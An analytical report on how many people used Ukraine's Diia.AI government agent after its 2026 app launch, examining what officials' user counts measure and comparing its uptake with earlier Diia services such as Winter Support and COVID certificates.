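The app version was an open beta, and Koval repeated the ministry's appeal for testers in an interview RBC-Ukraine published on 4 June. She invited users to order services and also to just chat with the agent, saying that each conversation helped improve it. Her main priority at that stage was collecting feedback, and she said new services would come gradually. Some of the early use was therefore testing the ministry had requested.

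The project had three outside backers. Google supplied the Gemini model and the cloud platform, and its vice president for government affairs and public policy in Europe, Annette Kroeber-Riel, called the launch "a revolution in communication between the state and the citizen". UK DIGIT, a British-funded project run by the Eurasia Foundation, gave what the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine called "expert support". The third was EGAP, a Swiss-funded programme for digital government in Ukraine run by the East Europe Foundation. The launch statement does not include how much money UK DIGIT or EGAP contributed, or what Ukraine pays Google. The payments to Google matter more as use of the agent grows, because a language model costs more to run when it handles more text.

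EGAP's *Diia.AI on smartphones* describes the launch in almost the same words as the ministry's statement, so it does not independently confirm what the agent could do.

### From 100,000 users to three million

Officials gave the user counts in interviews and opinion pieces, and their wording varied. The quotations from RBC-Ukraine are translations.

| Date | Users | Wording | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
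| First 24 hours | 100,000 | "tested by 100,000 users" | Koval |
| About 22 May 2026 | 1 million | "used by a million users" | razomua.media |
| "Two weeks" after the launch (published 4 June) | nearly 2 million | "almost 2 million users" | RBC-Ukraine |
| About 14 June 2026 | 3 million | "3 million citizens used an AI agent" | EconoTimes |
| Published 9 November 2026 | 3.7 million | "helped 3.7 million citizens" | RBC-Ukraine |

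The figure of one million users comes from a razomua.media report, published about a week after the summit, and Koval's opinion piece in the Kyiv Independent a few days later. Koval wrote that the count had "surpassed" one million within a week. The ministry does not appear to have issued a press release about the milestone. Both accounts probably rely on the same internal count, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the count is right.

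The figure of three million also comes from an indirect source. EconoTimes attributed it to the ministry in November, five months after the event, without naming the document. The same article cites a June ministry update for the portal's figures, and the three million may well come from there. According to EconoTimes, all three million people used the agent "to generate records and pay fines". This is probably a loose summary, since the agent also gives advice and Koval counted "users".

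Coverage of Diia.AI often makes small changes to what sources said. Koval said in her interview that "almost 2 million" people had used the agent, but RBC-Ukraine wrote in the highlights at the top of the same page that Diia.AI had already helped two million Ukrainians.

The app's user count almost certainly started from zero on 14 May. More than 350,000 people had already used the agent on the portal by then, so a combined count could not have been 100,000 a day later. In June, Koval also gave separate figures of almost two million for the app and over 350,000 for the portal. Adding them would not give a reliable total for Diia.AI, because some people must have tried both versions.

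### How fast the count rose

Dividing the new users in each period by the number of days gives a rough daily rate:

| Period | New users | Days | New users per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 |
| 15–22 May | 900,000 | 7 | about 130,000 |
| 22–28 May | about 1 million | 6 | about 165,000 |
| 28 May–14 June | about 1 million | 17 | about 60,000 |

The last two rates depend on the date of Koval's interview. She and her interviewer both spoke of two weeks since the launch, which would be 28 May, but RBC-Ukraine published the interview a week later, on 4 June. If her figure was current on 4 June, the agent gained about 77,000 users a day from 22 May to that date and about 100,000 a day over the next ten days. The 28 May date fits what Koval said, and it implies a fast first two weeks followed by a sharp slowdown, which is much more typical of a new product.

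A calculation that leaves out her figure is safer. In the 23 days from 22 May to 14 June, the agent gained two million users, or about 87,000 a day, a third less than in the week after the first day. Growth had therefore begun to slow within the first month, although it is unclear exactly when. If the agent reached its first million on 21 May, a day earlier than the table assumes, the slowdown was somewhat greater.

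In the app, the daily average over the following week was about 30% higher than the first day's figure. On the portal, by contrast, 4,364 people used the agent on the first day, and the total then rose by about 1,100 a day, reaching 20,000 in mid-September.

The need to update the app probably explains part of this. Many phones install updates overnight or a few days later, so a large share of Diia's users would not have had the icon on 14 May. Others would have noticed the agent only when they next needed the app, for example to show a document. News reports and word of mouth may also have contributed.

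At these rates, the app version passed the portal's eight-month total of 350,000 on about its third day. By mid-June, three million people had used it, or 12.5% of the app's 24 million users, which was half the 25% share that Ovcharenko had warned about during the portal test.

Even that was a big increase in the system's workload. If app users sent five or six messages each, as portal users did, they sent 15 to 18 million in a month, compared with about two million during the portal version's entire test. The real number could be lower, since someone who only wants to pay a fine may not need to write much. The user counts also don't measure how often the agent was slow or unavailable under this load.

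### Why the first day was so much bigger than on the portal

The agent had 100,000 users on its first day in the app, about 23 times the 4,364 it had on its first day on the portal. The larger user base explains only part of the gap. The app had about 24 million users in May 2026, four times the 6 million a year that Ovcharenko gave for the portal in the month after the agent launched there. If the same share of users had tried the agent in both places, the app would have had about 17,500 on the first day, but the actual number was nearly six times that.

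Frequent use of the app probably explains much of the rest. People typically visit the portal to apply for something and may not return for months, while the app holds documents they show in everyday life. At the end of 2025, 1.2 million people used Diia on an average day, according to dev.ua. If nearly all of them used the app, the agent's first 100,000 users equaled about 8% of the app's visitors on a normal day.

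There is no daily figure for the portal, so the comparison depends on a guess about how often people visited. If each of its 6 million users visited five times a year, the portal would have about 82,000 visitors a day, and 4,364 people would be about 5% of them. On that assumption, visitors were not much more likely to try the agent in the app than on the portal, and the agent had more users in the app because the app had far more visitors. If portal users came only twice a year, the agent would have drawn a larger share of visitors on the portal than in the app.

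The icon helped to turn visitors into users, but its position is probably less important than the number of people who see it each day. The Ministry of Digital Transformation's instructions list no steps between opening the updated app and tapping the icon, so it seems easy to find. The portal's chat is not hidden either, since the ministry said in July that users could start a voice conversation from the portal's home page.

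A chat may also be more useful in the app because the menus have become crowded. In August, a ministry official, apparently Koval, told the parliamentary committee that the app had gained so many functions that the ministry needed to redesign it to make services easier to find. With a chat, someone who does not know where to look can just type "I need an extract".

Traffic fine notices gave drivers another reason to open the chat. The ministry's statement does not show how many people first used the agent because of these notices.

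Publicity is a weaker explanation, because the portal launch also had plenty, including a presentation attended by the president, and drew fewer than 5,000 people on the first day. Familiarity may have helped more, since Ukrainians had another eight months to get used to AI chatbots before the agent reached the app.

### The 3.7 million figure

The next count came almost five months after the count of three million. In a column for RBC-Ukraine on 9 November 2026 about her first 100 days as minister, Ferchuk wrote that Diia.AI had helped 3.7 million citizens. She listed the figure alongside Diia's results "over 100 days" in one sentence and described it as the number of people helped "in three months" in another.

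Parliament appointed Ferchuk on 16 July, so her first 100 days ended on 24 October. She seems to use "100 days" and "three months" for the same period, because the column also uses both when describing the roughly 20 billion hryvnias in taxes that Diia.City companies paid. It is less clear whether the 3.7 million includes only people who used the agent in that period or everyone who had used it since May.

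| If the 3.7 million is | New users after mid-June |
|---|---|
| the total by 24 October | 700,000 in 132 days, or about 5,300 a day |
| the total by mid-August, three months after the app launch | 700,000 in 61 days, or about 11,500 a day |
| the number of people who used the agent in Ferchuk's first 100 days | unknown |

If it is a total for late October, growth had almost stopped by the summer. The agent would have gained users at about a twentieth of the first month's average rate of 97,000 a day. Some slowdown is inevitable because the count rises only when someone tries the agent for the first time, and the most curious people do so early. But about 20 million app users had still not tried the agent, so it had not run out of potential users.

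If the number covers only Ferchuk's 100 days, it is better news for the ministry, because 3.7 million people would have used the agent when it was no longer new. That is more than in the launch month, although over a period three times as long. Adding this number to the earlier three million could count many people twice. The total since May would be somewhere above 3.7 million.

Taken literally, the column supports this more favourable reading. Most of its figures cover the 100 days, including 421 new Diia.City companies and more than 32 million uses of Diia's services. But some look like running totals. For example, Ferchuk puts the 3.7 million next to the "over 1 million users" of Mriia, the ministry's education platform, which is unlikely to have gained all of them since July.

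The 3.7 million figure looks more like a running total than a count of new users since July. It is a plausible increase from three million, given that growth was already slowing in June. If the agent had attracted 3.7 million people since July in addition to its earlier users, the ministry would probably have had a much larger total to announce. The mid-August date in the table would fit both the trend and the phrase "in three months", though it would mean that Ferchuk used a figure almost three months old.

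The 3.7 million figure seems somewhat more likely to be a running total, but the evidence is thin. Ferchuk also does not say whether it includes users of the portal. If it is a running total for both versions, the app's share would be below 3.4 million and its growth after June even slower. The safest conclusion is that at least 3.7 million people had used Diia.AI, on the portal or in the app, by the time of her column.

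### What has changed since May

The agent has gained functions more slowly than Diia as a whole. Its main additions since the launch are the app functions described in Koval's July column for 24 Kanal, such as fetching a child's birth certificate, and access to credit histories, added in September. In Ferchuk's first 100 days alone, the ministry launched or updated more than 40 services across Diia, including online divorce and a digital form for reporting minor road accidents.

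The functions on Koval's list are useful but fairly simple, since none requires the agent to decide whether a person qualifies for something. Birth certificates and car registration documents already exist in digital form, so the agent only has to find them and display or share them. A donation is a payment that the user chooses to make.

In June, RBC-Ukraine asked Koval when the portal version would be able to issue documents other than the income certificate. She answered that the next big improvement would be voice, and did not name another document or a date.

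One obstacle is that the portal and the app have separate chats. The official who spoke to the committee in August called this a matter of architecture and said the ministry needed to build one assistant for both, which would understand the context of a request wherever the person made it. The official described the merger as a big task and gave no date.

The ministry was also working on a way for people to find a portal service in the app, tap it and continue on the portal without logging in again. This could make many more services available through the app's agent, even before it can complete them itself.

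Ferchuk told the same committee about AI Builder, a tool that should help the ministry launch many services quickly on the app and the portal. The ministry was still evaluating it. If it works, it might reduce the slow, service-by-service development that has limited Diia.AI since the portal test.

Diia.AI already notifies people of traffic fines and then handles the payment, and it could next do the same for property tax. The official said that Ukrainians owed about 5 billion hryvnias in taxes on land, property and luxury cars, and that many of them might not know it. The ministry planned to let people see and pay these debts in Diia from early September, and later to notify them of each new charge. The official did not say whether the notices would come through Diia.AI or through the app's ordinary notifications.

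## What the figure of one million users measures

The ministry has not said what a person had to do to count as one of Diia.AI's million users. Most likely, they had to send at least one message in the chat, but the number may also include people who only opened it and drivers who received a notice of a fine. The figure almost certainly does not mean that a million people got a document or made a payment.

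### What "used" could mean

Officials have used several verbs when describing the agent's users. Koval told RBC-Ukraine that the first day's 100,000 people had "used" the agent, but elsewhere she wrote that they had "tested" it. Ferchuk's verb was "helped", and in February the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine wrote that portal users had "experienced AI-powered interaction with the state". None of these looks like a technical term, so we can infer little from them about how the ministry counts users.

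At least five things could count as use:

| What the person did | Does it fit the officials' wording? |
|---|---|
| Opened the chat | Yes, in a loose sense |
| Sent a message | Yes |
| Received an automatic notice of a fine | Barely, but the software might count it |
| Got advice or looked up a record | Yes |
| Received a document or paid a fine | Yes, but officials would probably have said so |

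The officials who announced the totals did not explain which of these they meant.

The closest thing to a definition is Fedorov's set of figures for the first day on the portal. dev.ua reported that he gave "unique users" separately from messages and dialogues, so he was counting people, not visits. The ministry can do this fairly easily because portal users have to log in before they can type a request, according to the launch instructions UNN published, and the app records whose documents it holds. The later totals omit the word "unique", but the ministry probably still counts each person once.

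Even from the portal figures, it is unclear whether someone had to send a message to be counted as a user. The 4,364 people counted on the first day sent an average of 4.4 messages each, but if a third of them had only looked at the chat, the rest would have averaged 6.6, which is also plausible. Still, Fedorov's three figures look as if they came from a log of conversations, and the simplest way to count users from such a log is to count everyone with at least one conversation in it.

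If the app keeps a similar log, an automatic notice of a traffic fine could put a conversation on record for a driver who never wrote to the agent or opened the chat. Whether that driver counts as a "user" depends on how the ministry's developers wrote the query. Such drivers are probably a small part of the million, since only drivers who have been fined receive a notice, but the ministry has not published the number of notices.

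The last reading in the table, that a million people each completed a service, is hard to believe. Ferchuk wrote in a November column that people had used all of Diia's services more than 32 million times in 100 days, or about 2.2 million times a week. If a million people had each completed a service through the agent in its first week, that would equal almost half of Diia's normal weekly total, even though the agent could complete only three services. The two figures come from different months, and Ferchuk did not define a "use" either, but neither problem makes this reading much more plausible.

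Koval had invited testers to chat with the agent, so her figure of one million users presumably includes people who only chatted with it.

### How many portal users ordered a document

The ministry has published counts of both users and completed services only for the portal. About 30 people tried the agent there for every document it issued.

| Date | Certificates per 100 users | Messages per user |
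|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | 9.7 | 4.4 |
| Mid-September 2025 | – | 3.2 |
| 29 September 2025 | about 3 | – |
| March 2026 | about 3 | – |
| May 2026 | – | 5.7 |

The agent issued just over 1,000 certificates in September, 425 of them on the first day. Excluding that day, it issued about 575 certificates while gaining some 30,600 users, or fewer than two certificates per 100 new users. The ratio then recovered slightly, to about three per 100 between the end of September and March 2026.

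These figures are rough. The "over 6,000" certificates that RBC-Ukraine reported in March could mean 6,900, and the "more than 200,000" users could mean 240,000, so the true ratio for March was probably between 2.5% and 3.5%. Someone who ordered one certificate for a bank and another for a benefits office would also count as one user with two certificates, so the share of users who got a certificate was somewhat lower than the ratio.

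The agent did not necessarily fail the other 97%. The only document it could issue was an income certificate, which most people do not need in a given month. Someone who came for advice or to look up a record may have left satisfied, and others came only to test or attack the agent. The ministry has not divided its users into these groups, so the ratio shows only that the agent can have many users and issue very few documents.

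On the first day, 23% of all the income certificates ordered were ordered through the agent. This share is a much better measure than the number of users for judging whether people prefer to order a document by chat, because it compares the agent with the portal's ordinary menu and leaves out everyone who did not want a certificate.

### Why the portal's ratio does not apply to the app

The app offers different services from the portal, so its ratio could be well above or below the portal's 3%. Applying the 3% to the app's first million users would therefore give an unreliable estimate, of about 30,000 who completed a service.

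There are good reasons to expect a higher rate. Demand for residence extracts may differ from demand for income certificates, and a driver who gets a notice of a fine already has a reason to pay. Perhaps a large share of the people who open such a notice do pay.

On the other hand, trying the agent takes less effort in the app. A person who opens Diia to show a driving licence can tap the icon, type "hello" and leave. The ministry's request for testers would also have brought in people who did not need help with anything. If most of the first million were just curious, the ratio could be lower than 3%.

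It is also harder in the app to work out the number of users from the number of documents. According to Dovhaniuk, a parent can tick the names of several children and get extracts for all of them in one conversation. If the ministry reports how many extracts the agent has issued, that number will be higher than the number of people who received one.

At a ratio of 3%, the first million users would have completed about 30,000 services. At the portal's first-day ratio of 9.7%, they would have completed about 97,000. There is no good basis for choosing between these numbers or for assuming that the real number lies between them.

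### One million out of how many?

One million people is about 4% of the app's 24 million users. The portal version's 350,000 users are about 5% of the nearly 7 million portal users that razomua.media reported. So the agent reached nearly as large a share of users in about a week on the app as it had in eight months on the portal.

The 4% probably understates the share of people who tried the agent when they had the chance, because many of the 24 million would not have opened the app that week. Fedorov's figure for the end of 2025 was 1.2 million users a day. If different people had opened the app each day, the total for a week would have been 8.4 million, and one million is 12% of that. Since many people open the app on several days a week, the real share was probably higher.

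That is a lot of interest for a feature people could see only after updating the app. But 4% better measures how much of Diia's public the agent had reached, and 12% or more better measures how readily people tried it.

### What a running total leaves out

The figure of one million is a running total, so it can only rise. Someone who asked one question on 15 May and never returned was still counted when the total reached two million and then three. The total therefore doesn't show whether most of those people came to use the agent regularly or nearly all of them stopped after a day.

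Continued use of a product is usually measured by how many people use it in a given month and how many come back. The ministry has not published either figure for Diia.AI. The portal's message counts are a weak substitute. Users had sent an average of 3.2 messages each by mid-September 2025 and 5.7 by May 2026. The agent received almost six more messages for each user gained after mid-September. Some of the increase probably came from returning users.

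It could also have come from longer conversations or from a small number of very active users, and an average can't show which. Borniakov said that attempts to trick the agent made up a very large part of the portal's traffic. If 1,000 people had each sent 500 messages trying to trick it, they would account for a quarter of the two million messages, and the average for everyone else would fall to about 4.3.

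The total also doesn't show whether people got what they wanted. A user whose request failed, or who had to go back to the menu because the agent did not offer the service, counts as much as one who received an extract in two minutes. The portal collects users' ratings of the answers, but when the Ministry of Digital Transformation asked for more ratings in July 2026, it did not include any results. A steady fall in dislikes between the portal's first month and its tenth would be some evidence that the agent was improving.

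The ministry should already have most of the missing information. The portal saves the text of users' conversations, so its developers could count how many people came back and how many conversations ended with a certificate.

### Numbers that belong to something else

Several other figures of about one or two million appeared in the same months and are easy to mistake for the app's user count.

| Figure | Product | What it counts |
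|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Diia.AI in the app, after about a week | People |
| Almost 2 million | Diia.AI in the app, after about two weeks | People |
| Over 350,000 | Diia.AI on the portal, by May 2026 | People |
| About 2 million | Diia.AI on the portal, by May 2026 | Messages |
| Over 1 million | Support consultant | Dialogues |
| Almost 900,000 | Support consultant | People |
| Over 90% | Support consultant | Inquiries closed without a human operator |

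The two figures of two million are the easiest to mix up, because officials gave them only a few weeks apart.

The support consultant causes more serious confusion because its results look like a success rate for Diia.AI. RBC-Ukraine ended its March article on Diia.AI by saying that "the system" handled more than 90% of support inquiries, which a reader could easily take to mean that Diia.AI was solving nine out of ten problems. Razomua.media explained that the consultant was a different product, but its article on Diia.AI's million users also gave the consultant's million requests.

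The consultant runs on Microsoft's Azure, according to UNN's *AI consultant processed 90% of requests in Diia without operator involvement*, while Diia.AI runs on a different cloud. The consultant also does a different job. It handles support requests when something has gone wrong or is unclear, succeeds if no human has to step in, and does not issue documents.

The ministry has been much more open about the consultant's results, and its figures make it possible to judge whether the consultant saves anyone work. In 2025 Fedorov reported how many dialogues it had held and what share it had handled alone. He also reported that users found all the operators busy less than 0.01% of the time, down from between 5% and 7%, according to dev.ua's *AI consultant "Diia" independently conducted over 500,000 dialogues with citizens*. He said the operators' workload had dropped by 79%.

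The same dev.ua article reports that the consultant closed 198,164 of 251,627 requests (79%) in July 2025, but that only 27,800 of those, or 11% of all requests, were closed without an operator. The 27,800 figure is probably a mistake. It is close to the "over 27 thousand" requests that Medvedok reported for the pilot period, when the consultant was handling 52% of requests by itself, so dev.ua or its source may have combined two periods.

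"Closed" is also a generous measure. UNN reported that the consultant asks at the end of a conversation whether it has resolved the question, but the published 90% counts inquiries that did not need an operator. That figure might well include inquiries from people who gave up and left the chat.

The consultant's figures also show how a count of dialogues can end up reported as a count of people. Around the end of 2025, Fedorov said the consultant had independently processed more than a million inquiries, as quoted in razomua.media's *Diia's AI processed over 1 million requests*. In February, the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine wrote that it had helped "more than 1 million Ukrainians". But razomua.media's article in May gave over a million requests and almost 900,000 unique users. The May article may have used older data, in which case the number of people could have passed a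 million by February. It is at least as likely that someone at the ministry rewrote a million dialogues as a million Ukrainians.

Mistaking a count of dialogues for a count of people would be a small error for the consultant, since most people seem to have contacted it only once. It would matter more with Diia.AI. Its portal users started about 1.5 dialogues each on the first day alone, so a count of dialogues would have been almost 50% higher than a count of people. Nothing suggests that the app's million is a count of dialogues, and Koval spoke of "citizens" and "users" when she gave the app's totals, but the size of the possible error is a good reason to want a written definition of "user".

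### Did three million people get documents and pay fines?

EconoTimes reported in November that, according to the ministry, three million citizens used the agent in its first month "to generate records and pay fines". Taken literally, this would mean that everyone counted as a user came for one of the three services.

The article does not quote the ministry, and the claim is very unlikely. At the rate in Ferchuk's column, people use Diia's services about 10 million times a month. Three million people getting extracts or paying fines would equal roughly 30% of that monthly total, although the app alone has more than 70 services. The claim would also mean that almost nobody accepted Koval's invitation to chat or used the agent for advice.

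The phrase probably came from combining the number of users with the list of functions available at the launch, which is in the article's next paragraph. A writer who had both could easily have concluded that the users had used those functions.

Like EconoTimes, Razomua.media blurred this difference. After giving the figure of a million users, it explained that people now type a request "and receive a service". That fairly describes what the agent can do, but next to the number it reads as if a million people had done this.

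Ferchuk wrote that the agent had "helped" 3.7 million citizens but did not say how the ministry knew that it had helped them, so "used" is the safer word for all these totals.

### What the count is good for

The figure of one million users is still useful. Diia.AI had been in the app for about a week, so the first question was whether people would try it, and a count of users measures that well. It is also harder to inflate than a count of messages, because a person who sends thousands of messages is still counted once.

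The count also helps with planning because it gives a rough idea of the load on the system, which Ovcharenko had named as one of the challenges of moving to the app.

The open beta was also meant to attract a large number of testers. The developers wanted to see how people actually write to the agent, including people who make odd requests, spell badly or don't intend to order anything. Someone who asked three strange questions and left may have been more useful to them than someone who typed the example from the announcement and got an extract. A million people is an impressive result as a measure of how much material the test collected.

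Officials or journalists who want to show that the agent delivers public services well need numbers other than the user count.

### Five numbers that would settle it

The ministry published figures similar to some of these for the portal's first day or for the support consultant, so it should be able to produce them for the app:

1. **People who sent at least one message.** If this is close to a million, the count measures real contact with the agent. If it is 600,000, the rest only opened the chat or received a notice.
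2. **People who completed a service, for each of the three services.** The ministry should count each person once, so that a parent with three extracts does not appear as three people. It should also separate fines that people paid from notices that the agent sent.
3. **The chat's share of all residence extracts and fine payments in the app.** This is the equivalent of the portal's 23%. A high share after several months would mean that people had come to prefer the chat to the menu, even if they were a small part of the million.
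4. **People who came back.** The simplest version is the number of first-week users who wrote to the agent again a month later. For a service people need only occasionally, even 20% might be a good result.
5. **Requests that failed.** This should include wrong answers, refusals and conversations that people abandoned before getting the service they had asked for. It is the hardest of the five to measure, because someone would have to read a sample of conversations and judge them.

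The second and third would be the most informative, because together they would show how many people Diia.AI had served and whether it was changing how they used the app.

The ministry's targets do not require it to publish any of them. The Ministry of Digital Transformation's draft plan for carrying out Ukraine's AI strategy, *Операційний план заходів з реалізації у 2026-2028 роках Стратегії розвитку штучного інтелекту*, sets one target for Diia.AI, which is to have at least 20 services available through the agent by December 2027. This may reflect Ovcharenko's observation that 20 services account for 70% of all requests in Diia. If the ministry chose those 20, the agent could handle most requests, but the ministry could also meet the target with 20 services that hardly anyone ordered in the chat.

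Ferchuk told parliament's digital transformation committee in August that at the end of 2027 the key metric for the ministry's work on AI would be Ukraine's rise in international rankings of readiness to use AI, particularly in the public sector. Such a ranking would be an even weaker indication than the user count of whether someone who asked Diia.AI for an extract received it.

The draft plan includes an "AI transparency panel", a section of the ministry's AI website that would publish information about the algorithms used in public services. The panel is also due by December 2027. The plan does not mention usage or results, but the panel would be an obvious place to publish them.

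## How the uptake compares with Diia's earlier services

A week after the app launch, razomua.media wrote that Diia.AI had gained a million users "faster than any previous digital service" from the ministry. The article gives no source for this claim, which is wrong. Winter Support, a state payment of 1,000 hryvnias per person, received more than a million applications on its first day in both 2024 and 2025. President Zelenskyy said the Diia app had a million users within three days of its release in 2020.

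The figures for these services measure different things, though, and people had very different reasons for using each one, so the faster uptake of some is weak evidence about Diia.AI.

### Winter Support

The government first offered the payment in December 2024, under the name Winter eSupport. Any citizen living in Ukraine outside the occupied territories could claim 1,000 hryvnias, then about $24, plus the same amount for each child. They could spend it on things such as utility bills, medical services or transport, or donate it to the army.

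Applications opened on 1 December. 112.ua's *Winter support* reported that Zelenskyy announced more than a million within the first half-day, nearly 300,000 of them for children. NV's *2.5 million+ Ukrainians access governmental financial aid program in one day* (2024) put the first day's total at over 2.5 million, including 551,000 for children. Fedorov, the head of the ministry, called this "an absolute record for digital services". He also called the programme the most widely used online service in the world, which is certainly false. By the announced figures, the programme reached a million applications much faster than Diia.AI reached a million users, and did so about a year and a half before Diia.AI came to the app.

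The government repeated the payment a year later, starting on 15 November 2025. Zelenskyy said in the President of Ukraine's *Today, Our Winter Support Program Has Been Launched* (2025) that half a million applications arrived in the first two hours. Later that day he announced the first million, 106,000 of them for children, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Zelenskyy*. dev.ua's *In one day, 2.5 million Ukrainians submitted applications for UAH 1,000* reports that first-day applications again passed 2.5 million, and its *5 million Ukrainians have already applied for the winter thousand* (2025) reports that the total reached 5 million after two days.

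The 2025 figures are better evidence about Diia than the 2024 figures. In 2024 people could also get the payment through partner banks and Ukrposhta, the state postal service, so the first-day total may include applications made outside the app. In 2025 Ukrposhta did not start taking applications until 18 November.

One person could file several Winter Support applications, since a parent of two could file three. Officials reported children's applications separately, and subtracting them leaves about 1.95 million applications for adults on the first day in 2024 and about 2.2 million in 2025. These figures are close to the number of people who applied, since adults presumably applied only once for themselves. Even without the children's applications, Winter Support reached a million people in less than a day, while Diia.AI took about a week.

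Applying for Winter Support also took more steps than trying Diia.AI. Applicants had to find the service in the app, choose who the payment was for, select a National Cashback card (the bank card that receives this money from the state), confirm that they were in Ukraine and submit the form. To try Diia.AI, people had to update the app and tap an icon.

Money is the obvious explanation. People rushed to apply even though applications stayed open until 24 December and Zelenskyy said there was plenty of time for everyone. Within a few hours, dev.ua reported that Diia was working only intermittently under the load. Diia.AI had 100,000 users on its first day in the app, about a twenty-fifth of the number of applications Diia took on that day in November.

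Most of these applications also ended in a payment. In the first winter 14.4 million people applied, according to UNN's *Record number of Ukrainians applied for "winter support"*, and Zelenskyy later said that more than 14 million had benefited. The following winter 18 million people applied, 14.3 million of them through Diia.

It would be a weak defence of razomua.media's claim to say that Winter Support belongs to the ministries that fund social payments and that the digital ministry only provided the technology. Fedorov counted it as a digital service when he announced the record, and the traffic fines that people pay through Diia.AI don't belong to the digital ministry either.

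### The app's own first million

The Diia app is in some ways a fairer comparison, because it paid nobody and started with no users. Zelenskyy said in a speech on 22 April 2020 that a million Ukrainians had used the app in its first three days and that it had since reached 2.3 million users, according to the President of Ukraine's *Ukrainians should be able to get all services from the state online* (2020).

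The Diia app reached its first million users in less than half the time Diia.AI needed, if "used" meant the same thing in 2020 as in 2026, which there is some reason to doubt. SecureIDNews' *New Ukraine Diia digital ID is a hit with citizens* (2020) reports that more than 360,000 people downloaded a digital driving licence in the app's first week, a figure from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The licence was one of only two documents the app offered, so up to two-thirds of the first million users had not obtained the main thing the app was for.

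Some of them would not have been drivers, and others may have been unable to log in. At first Diia identified people through BankID, a login system run by banks, and only several leading banks took part, according to Global Voices' *Security concerns and legal ambiguities threaten the future* (2021). A person without an account at one of them could install the app but presumably not log in. If the president's million was a count of downloads, fewer people, perhaps far fewer, had logged in after three days. By contrast, everyone who uses Diia.AI has already logged in to Diia.

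The 2020 figure is therefore good but not conclusive evidence against the "fastest ever" claim. Winter Support is conclusive.

After the first million users, Diia.AI grew faster than the Diia app had. The app gained only 1.3 million more users over about the next ten weeks, an average of about 18,000 a day. Diia.AI had almost two million users two weeks after its launch and three million after a month, which the app had not reached after eleven weeks. This is probably because each new user in 2020 had to hear about Diia, install it and find a way to log in, while 24 million people had already done all three when Diia.AI launched.

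Fedorov's goal for the Diia app in 2020 was 10 million active users, which he called "mega-ambitious" in Ukrinform's *Fedorov hopes ten million Ukrainians will use Diia app this year*. The app did not reach that number until 2021.

### How big was the app in early 2021?

Sources disagree by more than a factor of two on how many users the Diia app had around the end of its first year. Ukrinform's *Number of Diia app users has grown almost five-fold over year* (2021) gives 2.5 million for the end of 2020 and 12 million for the end of 2021. Global Voices, writing on the app's first anniversary in February 2021, gives more than 6 million.

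The 2.5 million figure was probably already out of date by the end of 2020. Zelenskyy had announced 2.3 million users in April 2020, on the day he presented digital passports, and the app is unlikely to have gained only 200,000 more in the next eight months, with digital passports newly available. Ukrinform quotes Fedorov as saying, "In 2020, we reported that 2.5 million Ukrainians used Diia," which does not specify December. He may have been recalling an announcement from the spring or summer, which Ukrinform then dated to the end of the year. In that case, the "almost five-fold" growth in the headline is too high, and the number of users roughly doubled in 2021.

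The February figure of 6 million is also questionable, because the ministry was still using it half a year later. Ukrainian News Agency's *Number Of Diia Users Reaches 6 Million* quotes Fedorov as saying that "active users" had passed 6 million, apparently in the summer of 2021. Ukrinform's *Number of active users of Diia app exceeds 6M* covers the same statement, but its headline refers to users of the app and its text to users of the portal. Perhaps the February figure included everyone who had ever installed or logged in to the app, while the summer figure included only people who still used it, or the February figure may have combined the app with the portal. The ministry sometimes combined them, as in Ukrinform's *Ministry of Digital Transformation*, which reports that 10 million people use Diia's "products".

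According to Fedorov, the portal also had more than 12 million users by the end of 2021. That is well above the nearly 7 million reported for 2026. The numbers probably differ because the recent one covers a single year, while the older one covered everyone who had ever used the site.

For comparing services, about 6 million app users in mid-2021 and 12 million at the end of the year are the best figures available.

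### COVID certificates and the payment for vaccinated people

The ministry added COVID certificates to the app in the summer of 2021. A decision recognising them as equivalent to EU certificates came into force on 20 August, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *EC decision on mutual recognition of COVID certificates of Ukraine, EU* (2021). This gave people who wanted to travel to EU countries a practical reason to get one.

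Uptake of the COVID-19 certificates was quick but not exceptional. By 27 August, almost 300,000 people had a certificate in the app, and half a million had signed in over the previous week to get one, the Kyiv Post reported. By 24 September, five weeks after the EU decision, almost a million people had generated an international certificate in the app, according to the Kyiv Post's *Ukrainians can generate international COVID-19 vaccination certificate on Diia portal*.

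Several things slowed the uptake of COVID certificates in Diia. To get one, a person needed two doses of vaccine, an ID card or biometric passport, and an electronic signature. Only about 3.5 million Ukrainians were fully vaccinated at the end of August. Android users had to wait for Google to approve the new version of the app, and from 17 August the ministry let registered testers in gradually, as Kyiv Post's *Digital Transformation Ministry starts beta testing of COVID certificates in Diia* reported.

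A service that reached a million five times more slowly than Diia.AI was not necessarily less popular. The 300,000 certificates were equal to 8% or 9% of all fully vaccinated people, while Diia.AI's first million was about 4% of the app's users. (Some people got their certificates before 20 August, so the first week alone would give a lower share.)

In December 2021 the same certificate began to qualify people for 1,000 hryvnias, which the government offered to every fully vaccinated citizen under a programme called ePidtrymka, or "eSupport". Applicants needed a special bank card, which the state-owned Oschadbank and PrivatBank, Ukraine's largest bank, began to offer on 15 December. They could apply for the money in the Diia app from 19 or 20 December, depending on the bank, according to Interfax-Ukraine.

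PrivatBank's customers opened more than a million digital єПідтримка cards in the first 24 hours, according to the bank's announcement, *За добу клієнти ПриватБанку відкрили більше 1 мільйона цифрових карток єПідтримка*. This was the fastest million of 2021, but strictly speaking it was the bank's result, because people opened the cards in PrivatBank's own app, four days before Diia began to take applications.

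By Diia's own count, 5.5 million people had applied for the payments and 6.6 million had opened accounts by 28 December, according to *Some 5.5 million Ukrainians take advantage of offer* (President of Ukraine, 2021). That is about 600,000 applications a day over nine days. At an even pace, Diia would have passed a million applications on the second day, or sooner if there was a rush at the start. The applicants were about 41% of the 13.4 million people who had received two doses and equal in number to nearly half of the app's users, though many users had presumably installed it for the money.

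The size of a payment seems to affect uptake less than the number of people who can claim it. In early 2021 almost half a million Ukrainians applied in a month for a one-time quarantine relief payment of 8,000 hryvnias, according to the business news service UBN. The payment was worth eight times as much as ePidtrymka or Winter Support but drew far fewer people, presumably because only those who had lost work or income could claim it.

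### Services that few people need at once

eMaliatko, Diia's service for newborns, has not reached a million users at all. Parents file a single application for up to nine services, including registering the birth and claiming benefits. More than 600,000 families have used it, according to razomua.media.

eMaliatko could not have grown like Diia.AI, because families need it only when they have a baby, and far fewer than a million babies are born in Ukraine each year. But Razomua.media reports that the vast majority of birth registrations go through Diia, so eMaliatko is one of Diia's most successful services when measured by the share of potential users it reaches. Parents have a strong reason to apply, because the state now pays them 50,000 hryvnias when a child is born.

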